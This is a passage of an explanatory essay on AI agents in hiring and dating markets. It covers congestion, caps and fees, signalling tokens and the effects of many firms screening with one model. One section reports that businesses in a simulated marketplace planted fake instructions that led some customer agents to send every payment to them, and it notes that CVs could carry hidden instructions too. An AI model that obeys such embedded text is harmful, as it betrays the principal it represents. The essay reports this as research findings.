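Verified credentials go further, because an employer can confirm a degree or a previous job with whoever issued the record. BazaarBench suggests that reliable inspection would remove nearly all the profit from lying. The dishonest instruction raised the agents' average weekly earnings from $20 to $33. The researchers then recalculated earnings on the assumption that every inspection would reveal a missing or overstated item and the buyer would refuse it. Under that assumption, agents earned $17.65 with honest instructions and $18.18 with dishonest ones.

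A worker's ability is harder to check than the condition of a second-hand phone. In Galdin and Silbert's model, what employers could see on a worker's profile, including reputation, accounted for only about 3% of the differences in ability. Cover letters had carried information that the profiles lacked. An employer who checks credentials can catch Ana's delegate if it invents two years of experience. But a credential such as a degree certificate is the same in every application, so it can't show that Ana has thought about this job or wants it more than the others.

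Interviews can provide information that a profile lacks, and AI has made them much cheaper. In a 2025 field experiment, *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Interviews by the AI agent led to 12% more job offers and 17% more people still in the job after a month, which suggests that they gave recruiters useful information about the applicants.

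That result depends on applicants answering for themselves. An interview can act as a signal partly because it takes up the applicant's time, and it reveals ability because the applicant has to respond unaided. If an AI agent answers instead, the employer is again reading AI-written text. Automated interviews may also weaken the signal that an employer is interested. Applicants can infer interest when a manager spends an hour with them, but an employer whose software does the interviewing can invite everyone.

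Writing help can also make a market work better. *Signaling in the Age of AI* cites an experiment by Emma Wiles, Zanele Munyikwa and John Horton, *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (2023). Their tool mainly corrected spelling and grammar, and it improved job seekers' chances of being hired without making employers less satisfied with them. If errors had been a good sign of poor work, employers who hired the tool's users should have been less satisfied.

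One explanation is that spelling mistakes made good workers harder to recognise, and correcting them let employers see relevant experience that was already on the page. This fits Galdin and Silbert's finding that employers before ChatGPT paid for tailored letters but not detectably for general qualities such as clear English. That finding doesn't explain why correcting the English helped people get hired. The experiment dealt with résumés and the Freelancer.com study with short letters, so employers may have read the two differently.

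The comparison suggests that a useful delegate would have to tell the employer something specific to its applicant. A tool that turns a job post into a letter repeats the employer's own words, and would write much the same for any applicant. A delegate that knows Ana well could mention the one project of hers that resembles the job, which a less suitable applicant's delegate couldn't truthfully do. That letter would be informative however little effort it took to write, provided the employer could check that the project existed. On Freelancer.com, workers who spent longer editing the AI's draft were more likely to get the job, though Cui and colleagues' data can't show that the editing helped.

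Fees, caps on applications and limited tokens of interest could restore some of the sacrifice that applying once required. They would also reduce the volume of applications, which has itself become a problem. In Galdin and Silbert's data, the average job attracted 29 applications before ChatGPT and 63 afterwards. Employers appear to have considered about 12 of them before and only about 17 afterwards, so even an excellent letter was less likely to be read.

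## What happens when every agent can contact everyone?

The extra applications on Freelancer.com are an example of congestion, which occurs when participants receive more offers or requests than they can evaluate or answer in time. AI agents could make congestion much worse because they can send a thousandth application as easily as the first.

### The harm each sender does to the others

Suppose 100 people want work, there are 100 vacancies, and each employer has time to read 20 applications. Each person applies for the 20 jobs that suit them best. If the applications are evenly spread, every vacancy gets 20 and employers read them all.

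Now suppose Ana's delegate applies for all 100 jobs. The 80 jobs she would not otherwise have applied for get 21 applications each. If those employers read 20 at random, about 96 of Ana's applications get read. The other 99 people have about 76 fewer applications read in total, which is less than one each, so they would hardly notice.

Every other delegate has the same reason to apply everywhere. When they all do, each vacancy gets 100 applications and the employer reads a fifth of them. Each person still has 20 applications read on average, but only four of those are for the 20 jobs that suited them best. Nobody can fix this alone, because someone who went back to 20 careful applications would have only about four of them read.

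Employers could avoid the problem if they knew which applicants had chosen the job with care, and read those applications first. A tailored letter used to be a sign of that care, but it is a weaker sign now that AI can write one.

### How slow replies unravel a market

Waiting for replies can also congest a market, even when nobody sends a needless message. *Turnaround Time and Bottlenecks in Market Clearing* (Roth and Xing, 1997) studies the telephone "selection day" for clinical psychologists, which filled about 2,000 positions a year. A candidate needed only about one minute to reject an offer, and the employer needed about five more to make the next one.

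Roth and Xing simulated a market with 200 students and 50 employers, each with four positions. With no deadline, the market took more than 18 hours on average to reach a stable matching.

| Time since opening | Offers made so far | Students with at least one offer | Students who have heard from their eventual employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 400 | 89% | 43% |
| 2 hours | 532 | 96% | 58% |
| 5 hours | 682 | almost 99% | 76% |
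| When the market clears | 882 | 100% | 100% |

The first hour goes quickly because all the employers call at once. After that, most of them have an offer out for every position and must wait for a rejection. Each rejection lets one employer call one more student, who may then reject another employer. Towards the end, only one call happens at a time, so extra telephones would not help.

The real market closed after seven hours. By then, 16% of the simulated students had not heard from the employer they would have ended up with. Closing the market then left about 17 students and two employers who could form blocking pairs.

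Employers who fear being left with an empty position stop making offers in order of preference. Roth and Xing watched one programme fill five positions. Its directors first called their top two candidates and numbers 3, 5 and 12, who had promised to accept immediately. After 21 minutes they had hired numbers 3, 5, 8, 10 and 12, and number 4 never got an offer. An employer can reduce this risk further by making an offer before the market opens and demanding a quick answer. When many employers do this, hiring moves earlier and earlier, as it once did in the market for doctors.

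Delegates could speed this up greatly, but only if principals let them reject offers without asking. In the simulations, doubling the time per reply roughly doubled the time the market took to clear. At six seconds per rejection and new offer, the same market would clear in about 18 minutes. If delegates had to consult their principals and each exchange took a day, it would take about six months.

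Delegates might also hold offers longer. Shahidi and colleagues expect agents to start negotiations earlier, run many at once and keep them going, because their time costs so little. Roth and Xing simulated students who delayed when they held offers from two employers ranked next to each other on their list, neither of them their first choice. When students kept both offers until the deadline, a quarter of employers and 40% of students could form blocking pairs. The delays did not help the students, who received fewer offers because the whole market slowed down.

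Congestion is worst when employers want the same people. If all 50 employers rank the students identically, only 31% of students have an offer after seven hours, compared with 99% when the rankings are unrelated.

### Why more applications can leave both sides worse off

*Managing Congestion in Matching Markets* (Arnosti, Johari and Kanoria, 2021) models two kinds of wasted effort. Applicants send applications that nobody reads, and employers assess people who have already taken another job. Both are common in practice. The paper cites Andrey Fradkin's study of Airbnb, in which hosts rejected or ignored 49% of inquiries and only 15% led to a booking. An initial rejection made a guest half as likely to book anything.

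In the model, each applicant chooses how many applications to send, pays a small cost for each and takes the first offer. Employers assess their applicants one at a time, also at a cost, until someone suitable accepts or they run out of applicants.

Suppose there are two applicants for every job, and a job is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Half the applicants can be hired, so they could gain 0.5 each on average, but they keep at most about 0.15 because they spend the rest competing with each other. Making applications cheaper does not solve this, because if the cost of an application halves, everyone sends twice as many, each is half as likely to succeed, and total spending stays the same.

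This probably overstates what applicants with AI agents would waste, because the model describes a market so large that there is always another vacancy to apply for. In a market with 10,000 vacancies, an agent that pays a tenth of a cent per application would spend at most $10, since it would then have applied for every job. Employers would still have to deal with the applications.

When jobs outnumber applicants, making it easy to apply can wipe out employers' gains from hiring. Suppose finding one suitable applicant costs an employer a fifth of the value of a hire. If applying is easy enough, many suitable applicants will have accepted another job by the time the employer assesses them. Some employers give up, which reduces competition for applicants, until about one suitable applicant in five is still available. The remaining employers must then find five suitable applicants, on average,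 to hire one. That costs as much as the hire is worth, so employers gain nothing.

The model treats every suitable job as equally good, so it leaves out the main benefit of applying widely, a better match. *Exposure Design for Two-Sided Platforms* (Ikegami, 2026) allowed for differences between jobs, using a month of data from a site where doctors find short-term work. Showing doctors more jobs produced the largest gains. When the number of jobs shown stayed the same, even the best selection of jobs did no better than the existing market.

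But Ikegami's model leaves out most congestion by assuming that two doctors almost never see the same post at the same time. That is justified only if the number of doctors is small compared with the square root of the number of posts. The site had 1,132 doctors and 2,446 posts, and the square root of 2,446 is about 49. If every doctor looked at one random post, about 37% of doctors would be looking at the same post as someone else.

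### How much communication a stable matching needs

Gonczarowski, Nisan and colleagues (2014) proved in *A Stable Marriage Requires Communication* that no procedure, however clever the agents using it, can find a stable matching with far fewer messages in every market. They counted yes-or-no questions about people's preferences, such as whether Ana prefers X to Y. With n people on each side, finding a stable matching takes on the order of n² questions in the worst case. For 10,000 workers and 10,000 jobs, that is on the order of 100 million questions, or thousands per participant.

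The result holds for any yes-or-no questions and for procedures that make random choices, even if the matching only has to share most of its pairs with a stable one. Just checking whether a proposed matching is stable or far from stable can take on the order of n² questions.

It would not help if the workers' agents pooled everything they knew and the employers' agents did the same. A blocking pair depends on one fact from each side: Ana would leave her job for X, and X would take her. Each group could list the pairs its members would like to form, but the two groups would still have to find out whether any pair was on both lists. The proof uses a known result that two parties with long lists cannot, in general, check for an overlap without exchanging a lot of information.

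Typical markets may need much less communication. If preferences are random, the Gale-Shapley procedure takes about n log n proposals on average, or about 92,000 when each side has 10,000 people. Even 100 million questions are a serious obstacle only when answering them requires an interview or a decision by the principal.

### What happens when agents also do the reading

Employers can also use agents to read applications, which would solve the problem in the first example. If every employer's agent reads all 100 applications, Ana's extra applications no longer displace anyone else's. Each employer can also choose from 100 people rather than 20.

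Interviews are the next thing in short supply. Suppose there are 100 employers and 100 applicants, and each employer interviews five people. If the employers' agents spread their choices evenly, each applicant gets about five interviews. If they all choose the same five applicants, those five get 100 invitations each and the other 95 get none. At most five employers can then hire in the first round, and the rest have to start again.

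Employers can also automate interviews, but applicants who answer in person still have to find time for them. If an applicant's agent answers instead, an employer could hold thousands of interviews, but it would learn only what the agent knows about the applicant. Similarly, two dating agents can exchange messages all night, but the people they represent may have time for only one or two dates a week. Reading many applications or profiles quickly therefore helps most when agents can judge well which few people should meet.

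### A simulated flood of requests

In the same Strange Loop Canon essay that compared free text with standard forms, Rohit Krishnan and Alex Imas simulated a market in which customers' agents send requests to service providers. Once every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, their response rate fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare fell by 88%.

The extra requests would have lowered the response rate only to 9.6% if providers had kept answering the same number. The rate fell to 2%, which means they answered about a fifth as many requests as before. Something in the simulation must therefore make providers answer fewer requests in total when their inboxes are full.

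People sometimes give up on a full inbox, but an agent could discard the hopeless requests and answer the promising ones, and welfare would then probably fall much less. The essay assumes that handling so many requests takes a lot of computing power, and it subtracts search costs from the value of the matches, so the 88% figure depends on how large those costs are. The figure is better evidence that flooding can destroy most of a market's value than of how much it would destroy.

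Krishnan and Imas then introduced prices, which restored most of the lost welfare. An agent can use a price to show how strongly its principal wants a service, so customers no longer have to contact every provider. They concluded that prices remain essential, but they reported no test of message caps or other limits in the essay. Prices also suit a market for contractors much better than one for dates or hospital residencies.

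### Magentic Marketplace

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market with AI agents for both customers and businesses. The customers' agents searched for a Mexican restaurant or a contractor, asked questions and paid, while the businesses' agents answered and proposed orders. The smaller market had 33 customers and 99 businesses, and the larger had 100 customers and 300 businesses. An order had value only if it included everything the customer had asked for, and the customer's gain was that value minus the price.

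When the software gave agents the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible customer welfare. Agents generally did worse when they had to search for themselves, but the leading models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, still did better than simply choosing the cheapest business with the right items.

Longer lists of search results made the agents' choices worse. In the larger restaurant market, raising the number of results from 3 to 100 reduced customer welfare by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was running with minimal reasoning and might have done better with more. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more as the list grew, but this did not improve its choices. An employer's agent could also choose worse from a long list of applicants,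 even if reading each application takes almost no effort.

The agents also strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. They chose it 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the market, and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues report a 10- to 30-fold advantage for being first, but the ratio was only 4.5 for GPT-4.1 in the contractor market, where it chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%.

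Taking the first proposal does no harm if the proposals are equally good. In a related test of whether agents favoured businesses at the top of a list, all the businesses were identical. If they were also identical in this test, it shows that agents do not wait to compare proposals, but not how much this harms their principals. The harm would be greater when poor matches answer first, and Bansal and colleagues suspect this is partly why longer lists did so much damage. In hiring, the same habit would favour applicants whose agents respond within seconds of a job being posted.

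Some businesses in the simulation manipulated their listings with invented awards, false reviews, warnings about competitors and text disguised as instructions to the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these tactics. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often led them to send every payment to the manipulative business. An applicant could hide similar instructions in a CV for an employer's agent to read.

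Businesses in *Magentic Marketplace* serve anyone who pays instead of choosing their customers, so it is not a matching market and its results cannot show how applicants crowd each other out. The models it used were also at least a year old by late 2026. Bansal and colleagues have published the code, so other researchers can check whether newer models compare more offers before they choose.

### Caps and fees

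The simplest remedy for congestion is a limit on applications. In the example with 100 jobs, a cap of 20 per person would bring back the original outcome, in which employers read every application. Arnosti and colleagues found that when easy applications have wiped out employers' gains, some cap makes both employers and applicants better off. If finding a suitable applicant costs a fifth of the value of a hire, the best cap for employers gives them 48% of what they would gain if assessing people were free. When applicants outnumber jobs and applying is easy, the right cap saves nearly all the effort that applicants would otherwise waste.

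Employers and applicants may want different caps on applications, but in every case that Arnosti and colleagues computed, a single cap could give each side at least three-quarters of what it would get from its ideal cap. A cap slightly reduces the number of matches, and one cap may not suit everyone. If it restricts only the most able applicants, less able ones may start applying in their place.

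Charging a fee for each application can have the same effect on employers as a cap. Applicants do worse than under a cap because they also pay the fee, unless the platform returns the money. The freelance sites that merged to form Upwork used to cap applications, and Upwork later made freelancers pay for them with credits called Connects. Shahidi and colleagues expect more platforms to charge for actions that agents have made too easy. Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, already lets website owners charge agents for reading their pages.

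Fees also favour people with money. A $5 fee may deter someone who has been out of work for months and badly wants the job, but not a well-paid applicant who is only curious. A cap avoids this, but it works only if the platform can tell who is behind each account. Otherwise, an agent can open five accounts for its principal and get five times the allowance.

### Who may write first, and scarce tokens

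Some platforms let only one side make the first approach. Yash Kanoria and Daniela Saban studied this rule and concluded that the more selective side should go first. Suppose the women on a dating site would accept one man in 20, and the men would accept one woman in four. If men write first, to every woman they like, it takes 20 messages on average to produce a match, compared with four if women write first.

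A rule that women write first works only if their agents write just to men the women like. If the agents write to every man in case he is interested, the men get too many messages instead. A rule about who writes first therefore probably also needs a cap on messages when agents write them.

A platform can also leave the number of applications unlimited but give each person a few tokens to signal special interest. Economists looking for academic jobs can send such a signal to two employers. In an online dating experiment by Soohyung Lee and Muriel Niederle, people could attach a virtual rose to a few of their proposals, and a rose substantially raised the chance of acceptance.

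Suppose each of the 100 applicants in the first example has two tokens to attach to applications. Employers receive two each on average and can read those applications first, so most people can be sure that their two favourite employers will consider them. An agent that writes faster cannot weaken the signal, because the platform fixes the number of tokens. Faithful delegation matters more, however, because the agent now has to know which two jobs its principal wants most.

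It also has a reason to be strategic. If 50 people send a token to the same popular employer, who can read only 20 applications, Ana's token may do more good at her third choice. Peter Coles, Alexey Kushnir and Muriel Niederle showed in theory that tokens can increase the number of matches, because employers waste fewer offers on people who would refuse them. But as Arnosti and colleagues note, Kushnir has also shown that badly coordinated signals can reduce that number.

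### Recommendations that spread attention

A dating site can reduce congestion by recommending popular people less often. Sekiya, Otani and colleagues tried this on CoupLink, a Japanese service that has had more than 1.5 million users (*Integrating Predictive Models into Two-Sided Recommendations*, 2026). Men usually send the first "like", and if the woman likes the man back, they can message each other. For each possible pair, the existing software predicted whether both would log in and whether each would like the other. It then showed each man the women he was most likely to match with, so the same few women appeared on many men's lists.

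The new method is a version of deferred acceptance that limits the number of likes or matches each woman can expect to receive. Once a woman reaches her limit, the software shows the remaining men someone else. Sekiya and colleagues assumed that a woman who gets several matches in a day pursues only one of them, so they measured success in "effective" matches. If she expects five matches, each counts as about a fifth of an effective match. In a simulation of a simpler version, which capped the number of men who saw each woman, total matches fell by about 5% and effective matches rose by about 5%.

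Sekiya and colleagues then introduced the new method in Kanto, Japan's most populous region, and compared the results with two other regions. The number of likes rose, but women's chance of getting a match hardly changed, and messaging fell. When the researchers excluded the most congested 0.1% of daily records, which came from women who received many likes but rarely went on to exchange messages, both effective matches and the chance of a match increased. The method was meant to have this effect, but the calculation leaves out the women who lost attention.

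CoupLink could influence the men's behaviour because it chose which women to recommend to them. If a man's agent can search the whole site and contact anyone, it can ignore the recommendations and write to the same popular women as before. The site would then have to limit messages as well.

A clearinghouse would remove congestion in offers, since a computer can work through hundreds of rejections in a moment, but interviews would still be congested because they take place before anyone submits a list.

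## What happens when both sides rely on the same AI models?

An applicant's agent and an employer's agent may well run on the same model, or on similar ones, and this can distort who gets scarce interviews in two ways. A screening model may rate a text more highly because that model, or a similar one, wrote it. And when many employers screen with the same model, they all make the same mistakes. Either problem can occur without the other, since the first can arise with a single employer and the second can affect applicants who wrote every word themselves.

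### Models that judge their own writing

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) tested whether models favour their own writing, using 2,245 real résumés from before AI writing tools were common. The researchers removed each résumé's summary and had each of nine models write a new one from the rest of the résumé, at a typical human length. Each model then picked the stronger of its own summary and the human-written one. Both described the same career, so the applicant's qualifications couldn't explain the choice.

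The model's summary might have been better written, so the researchers controlled for quality in two ways. They adjusted statistically for features such as length, tone, sentence structure and closeness to the rest of the résumé, and they asked 18 people to judge some of the pairs without knowing who had written which summary. After the statistical adjustment, five of the larger models still picked their own summary 67 to 82 percentage points more often than the person's. With a gap of 82 points, GPT-4o would pick its own about 91 times in 100. The three models compared with human judges also tended to pick their own summary when the judges thought the person's was better.

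Many applicants only ask a model to polish what they have written. The preference was generally weaker when models polished existing text instead of writing from scratch, but it mostly remained.

Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each pool contained two versions of five people's résumés, one with the person's own summary and one with a summary written by the screening model, and the model shortlisted four of the ten. The versions with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation, with the largest gaps in business fields such as sales and accounting. But only half the résumés in each pool had the model's summary, and if every applicant used the model, none of them would have this advantage.

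The researchers tried two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. The other was a majority vote among the screening model and two small models with little or no self-preference.

| Self-preference over human text | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82% | 79% | 72% |
| Instruction to ignore the source | 61% | 30% | 60% |
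| Vote with two small models | 30% | 23% | 29% |

The vote looks like the better remedy, but it may work partly by making the decision more random. If two coin tosses replaced the small models, GPT-4o would decide the outcome only when the coins disagreed, which is half the time, and the measured bias would fall from 82% to 41%. An employer would also want to know whether the vote picks better applicants, which the bias figure doesn't measure.

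### A model's own style or a shared one

These results may reflect a preference for AI prose over human prose, rather than for GPT-4o's own writing in particular, because the researchers never had GPT-4o choose between a person's summary and one by DeepSeek-V3. Their comparisons between models suggest that a general preference for AI prose is part of the explanation. After the researchers adjusted for quality, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of the other two models by 12% and 15.5%. Llama 3.3 showed little preference either way, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. When the researchers used human judgements to measure quality, none of the three models had a statistically clear preference for its own summaries over another model's.

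Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found a general preference for AI prose among models. They had five models choose between products, scientific papers or films. In each choice, a person had written one description and a model had written the other, often a different model from the one choosing. The researchers gave people the same choices to check whether the AI descriptions were just better. The table shows how often each group chose the item that GPT-4 had described.

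| | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 89% | 36% |
| Papers | 78% | 61% |
| Films | 70% | 58% |

Only 13 people took part, about six for each kind of item, so the human figures are rough. For films described by the older GPT-3.5, people and models chose the AI version almost equally often. For products, the gap between people and models is too large to dismiss, but a shopper's choice between products is quite different from an employer's choice between people.

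*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to hiring with AI on both sides. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models scored the letters from 1 to 10. AI wrote all the letters, so a general preference for AI writing over human writing couldn't affect the results.

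The nine evaluators largely gave their higher scores to the same writers. When they saw only the letters, those by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.45 points above average and those by Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, scored 0.53 below. The differences shrank when the evaluators also saw the CV, with the best writer only 0.12 points above average. Self-preference then stood out more, at 0.22 points for DeepSeek V4 Flash, 0.19 for GPT-5-mini and almost nothing for Claude Haiku 4.5.

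Measurable features of the writing explained nearly all of this. Close resemblance to the job advertisement helped a letter most, followed by readability. GPT-4o-mini's letters resembled the advertisement most and did very well when judged alone, although as an evaluator GPT-4o-mini gave resemblance less weight than any other model did. Employers on Freelancer.com gave less weight to this kind of tailoring once AI made it effortless, but the screening models still favored it.

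Together, the three studies suggest that models prefer similar prose, and that some also prefer their own, though less strongly. An applicant may therefore do better writing with the model whose prose most evaluators prefer than with the model that will read the application.

To see how much this could matter, Pagan and colleagues gave the 25 stronger candidates for a job letters from one model and the 25 weaker ones letters from another. In the worst pairing, the difference between models pushed about two of the stronger candidates out of the top half. Ordinary variation in scores displaced another two, as it did even when the same model wrote every letter. The researchers chose the candidates for each job themselves, and no recruiter checked that those they classed as stronger were.

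### When the two agents talk first

Unlike a cover letter, an applicant's agent can answer questions. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) tested a procedure in which the employer's agent, which saw only the job posting, asked about requirements, and the candidate's agent, which saw only the résumé, answered with evidence from it. Both agents updated their scores as they talked, usually for up to eight rounds, and fixed rules turned the scores into a pass or a fail. A pass meant only that a person would look at the application.

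The researchers compared this with a single judgement by one model that saw both documents. They used 200 job postings, each with a strong, a borderline and a weak résumé, and ran both procedures with GPT-5.5 and again with Claude Opus 4.7. No weak résumé passed under either procedure. The table shows how many strong and borderline résumés passed, out of 200 in each row.

| | Single judgement | Two agents | Lost access | Gained access |
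|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, strong | 192 | 186 | 6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5, borderline | 8 | 50 | 0 | 42 |
| Opus 4.7, strong | 189 | 184 | 10 | 5 |
| Opus 4.7, borderline | 15 | 29 | 5 | 19 |

Conversation mostly helped borderline applicants, but it didn't have the same effect as lowering the pass mark, because some strong applicants lost their place. The two procedures still passed different applicants when Gao and Jiang lowered the pass mark for the single judgement until both passed similar numbers of borderline applicants. With GPT-5.5, 43 applicants then passed the single judgement in all three runs and 36 passed the two-agent procedure in all three, but only 24 did both.

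Some of these decisions were hard to repeat. The researchers took applicants who had passed the two-agent procedure three times and ran it three more times. Of the 36 applicants whom both procedures had consistently selected, 34 passed every time, compared with 11 of the 20 whom only the two-agent procedure had consistently selected. The gap was clear with GPT-5.5 but uncertain with Opus 4.7. Overall, the two procedures were about equally repeatable (80% and 85%), so poor repeatability was mainly a problem in cases where the agents' conversation had changed the outcome.

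The experiment can't show that talking caused the changes, because the two-agent procedure also made more model calls, combined the scores differently and rejected anyone with too few of the listed skills before the conversation began. The candidate's agent had only the résumé, so it couldn't add anything the résumé left out. GPT-5.5 both wrote and judged the résumés, and there were no real applicants whose later work could show which procedure chose better. The study compared procedures, not pairings of models, so it doesn't show whether a candidate's agent does better when it runs on the same model as the employer's.

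### Two firms, with one model or two

Shared mistakes are a problem even if no model is biased toward its own writing. Suppose Carla joins the market of Ana, Ben, X and Y. Ana would be the best hire for both firms, followed by Ben and then Carla, but the firms have to rely on a model's scores. Ana and Carla would rather work for X, and Ben for Y.

Both firms use a model that wrongly ranks Ana last, after Ben and Carla. Ben gets his first choice, Y, Carla gets hers, X, and Ana gets no job.

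Now suppose Y switches to a model that ranks all three correctly. When the workers propose, X turns Ana away in favour of Carla, so Ana applies to Y, which drops Ben for her. Ben applies to X, which drops Carla. Ana ends up at Y and Ben at X.

Two people get jobs in both cases. With two models, the firms hire the two best applicants, but both applicants get their second choice. With one model, the best applicant has no job, but both people hired get their first choice.

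Economists call the use of one model by many firms monoculture, and the alternative polyculture. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan's *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021) models two firms that can each rely on their own judgement or on a more accurate shared algorithm. The firms can hire worse people when both use the algorithm, even though it would be the better choice for either firm hiring alone.

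### Why applicants may prefer a shared score

*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) extended this to a large market. All firms prefer applicants with higher true values, but each firm sees only a score, which is the applicant's true value plus a random error. An applicant's error is the same at every firm under monoculture and independent across firms under polyculture. Applicants have random preferences over firms, and the outcome is a stable matching. In this model, that means every firm sets the same minimum score, and applicants choose their favourite among the firms where they reach it.

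Under monoculture, anyone above the minimum score has an offer from every firm, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice. Under polyculture, an applicant has many chances to get a lucky score, so the minimum has to be higher to keep the number of hires the same. With enough firms, almost everyone gets a very lucky score somewhere, if extreme errors are rare enough. Luck then gives almost no one an advantage, and firms hire almost exactly the best applicants.

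In one of the paper's simulated markets, there are jobs for half the applicants and the errors are as large as the real differences between people. The model's formulas give these chances when there are very many firms:

| Applicant's true position | Shared score: gets first choice | Separate scores: gets any job | Separate scores: gets first choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th percentile | 40% | almost 0% | 0% |
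| 60th percentile | 60% | almost 100% | 10% |
| 90th percentile | 90% | almost 100% | 40% |

The result is surprising because people usually worry that an applicant rejected by one firm under monoculture will be rejected by all of them. That does happen here, but an applicant who gets an offer from one firm also gets offers from the rest. The number of people without a job doesn't change, because it depends on the number of jobs. Firms are worse off under monoculture because the average person they hire is at about the 67th percentile, compared with the 75th under polyculture.

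Whether an applicant should want a shared score depends on their ability and attitude to risk. Someone at the 40th percentile clearly gains from it. For someone at the 60th, a shared score brings a much better chance of a first choice but also a 40% risk of having no job, so they might reasonably prefer separate scores.

The model treats scoring mistakes as random, so it is of little use for studying an AI model that consistently underrates a particular group. It also assumes that all firms want the same qualities, which may be reasonable for employers in one industry but is much less so for dating. Peng and Garg expect a shared score to do more harm where preferences differ, because it would give less weight to the qualities that make someone right for a particular partner.

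### When firms can't start again

The finding that the same number of people get jobs depends on firms continuing to make offers until their posts are full. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, Bastani and Chen, 2025) instead studies a single round of interviews. All firms see the same scores, decide at the same time whom to interview, and make an offer to everyone who passes. An applicant with several offers picks one at random.

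Suppose 100 applicants have scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, where the score is the chance of passing an interview. Two firms can each interview 20 people, and anyone who would pass at one would pass at the other. If both firms interview the top 20, about 18 people pass and get jobs. If they divide the top 40 instead, about 32 do.

Neither firm would gain by going back to interviewing the other's candidates. Even a candidate certain to pass would have two offers and accept each half the time, so interviewing that person would add only half a hire on average. Interviewing the weakest of the top 40, who has a 60% chance of passing and no other offer, adds 0.6 of a hire. The gain from spreading out grows with the number of firms. With ten firms that can each interview only a tiny share of the applicants, total hires approach ten times what they would be if every firm interviewed the same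 people.

Firms acting in their own interest would come close to the best possible total, but only if they knew whom the others were interviewing. Baek and colleagues show that a firm might need hundreds of observations to work this out from its own hiring record. They conclude that the platform has to reveal how many firms are pursuing each candidate. An employer's agent could use that information immediately, but the information might also help employers coordinate in ways that hurt applicants.

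Which model fits better depends on how quickly firms can run another round. If agents handle everything up to the offer, firms can try again within minutes, and the stable matching in Peng and Garg's model is a reasonable prediction. If managers have to interview in person, a wasted round may leave the post empty for months.

### How different are different models?

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two models each miss 20% of good applicants. If their errors are unrelated, 4% of good applicants are missed by both. If the second model misses half of the good applicants the first one misses, 10% are missed by both.

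*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

The researchers also had 20 models score real résumés for real job descriptions. When 20 firms each used a different model and interviewed their top quarter, about 20% of applicants got no interviews. The share would have been 0.3% if the models' rankings were unrelated, and 75% if every firm used the same model. Some of the applicants without interviews were probably unsuitable for the job, so not all of these rejections were mistakes.

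In simulated matching markets, Kim and colleagues confirmed that when all firms used one model, applicants who got jobs were happiest with them and extra applications mattered less. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to get a job as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms' rankings were unrelated. But firms did best when each used one of the newest models from different developers. Although these models' errors were more alike than those of randomly selected models, their accuracy more than made up for it, so an employer shouldn't choose a worse model just to be different.

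Some of the similarity comes from post-training, the stage that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) tested ten models before and after this stage. Each model repeatedly chose between two applicants for an interview, and the researchers varied the name and graduation date of one of them. The share of cases in which at least nine of the ten models usually rejected the same applicant rose from 5.6% before post-training to 17.3% after. If a coin toss had decided each model's result for each applicant, the share would have been about 1%.

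Much of this increase probably reflects better judgement, because the trained models paid more attention to skills and experience. But eight of the ten also became less likely to choose older applicants. Among applicants aged 45 or over, 20.1% were rejected by nearly all the models, compared with 14.5% of those aged 35 or under. Adding another model with the same bias wouldn't help older applicants. The study used fairly small open models and lists of traits instead of full résumés, so the rates may differ for the systems employers buy.

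Others think the overall danger is modest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) attributes polyculture's advantage to the extra information in many independent estimates. Firms could keep that information while sharing one score if the score averaged those estimates. The paper also argues that monoculture can do only modest harm to total welfare when firms can rationally choose whether to adopt the common technology. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) likewise finds no grave risk to overall welfare in its model. Neither welfare result rules out harm to particular applicants, because a market can do well in total even if those whom every model underrates are repeatedly rejected.

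### What candidates will do when they know the model

The studies so far hold applicants' behaviour fixed, but an applicant who learns which model screens the applications has a reason to adapt to it. The simplest way is to write with the same model, or with one whose style it scores highly. A more thorough agent would write 100 drafts, have the screening model score them all, and send the best. This could work well, because the evaluators in Pagan and colleagues' study gave nearly the same score each time they rated the same application. The agent would still have to guess the employer's instructions to the model.

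A shared model makes this tuning more worthwhile. If every firm uses the same score, a tenth application gives an applicant no new chance of being overrated, but a better draft raises the applicant's score at every firm. Agents would then have less reason to send many applications and more reason to optimise each one. That would ease congestion but make the scores less informative about applicants, as happened with tailored cover letters.

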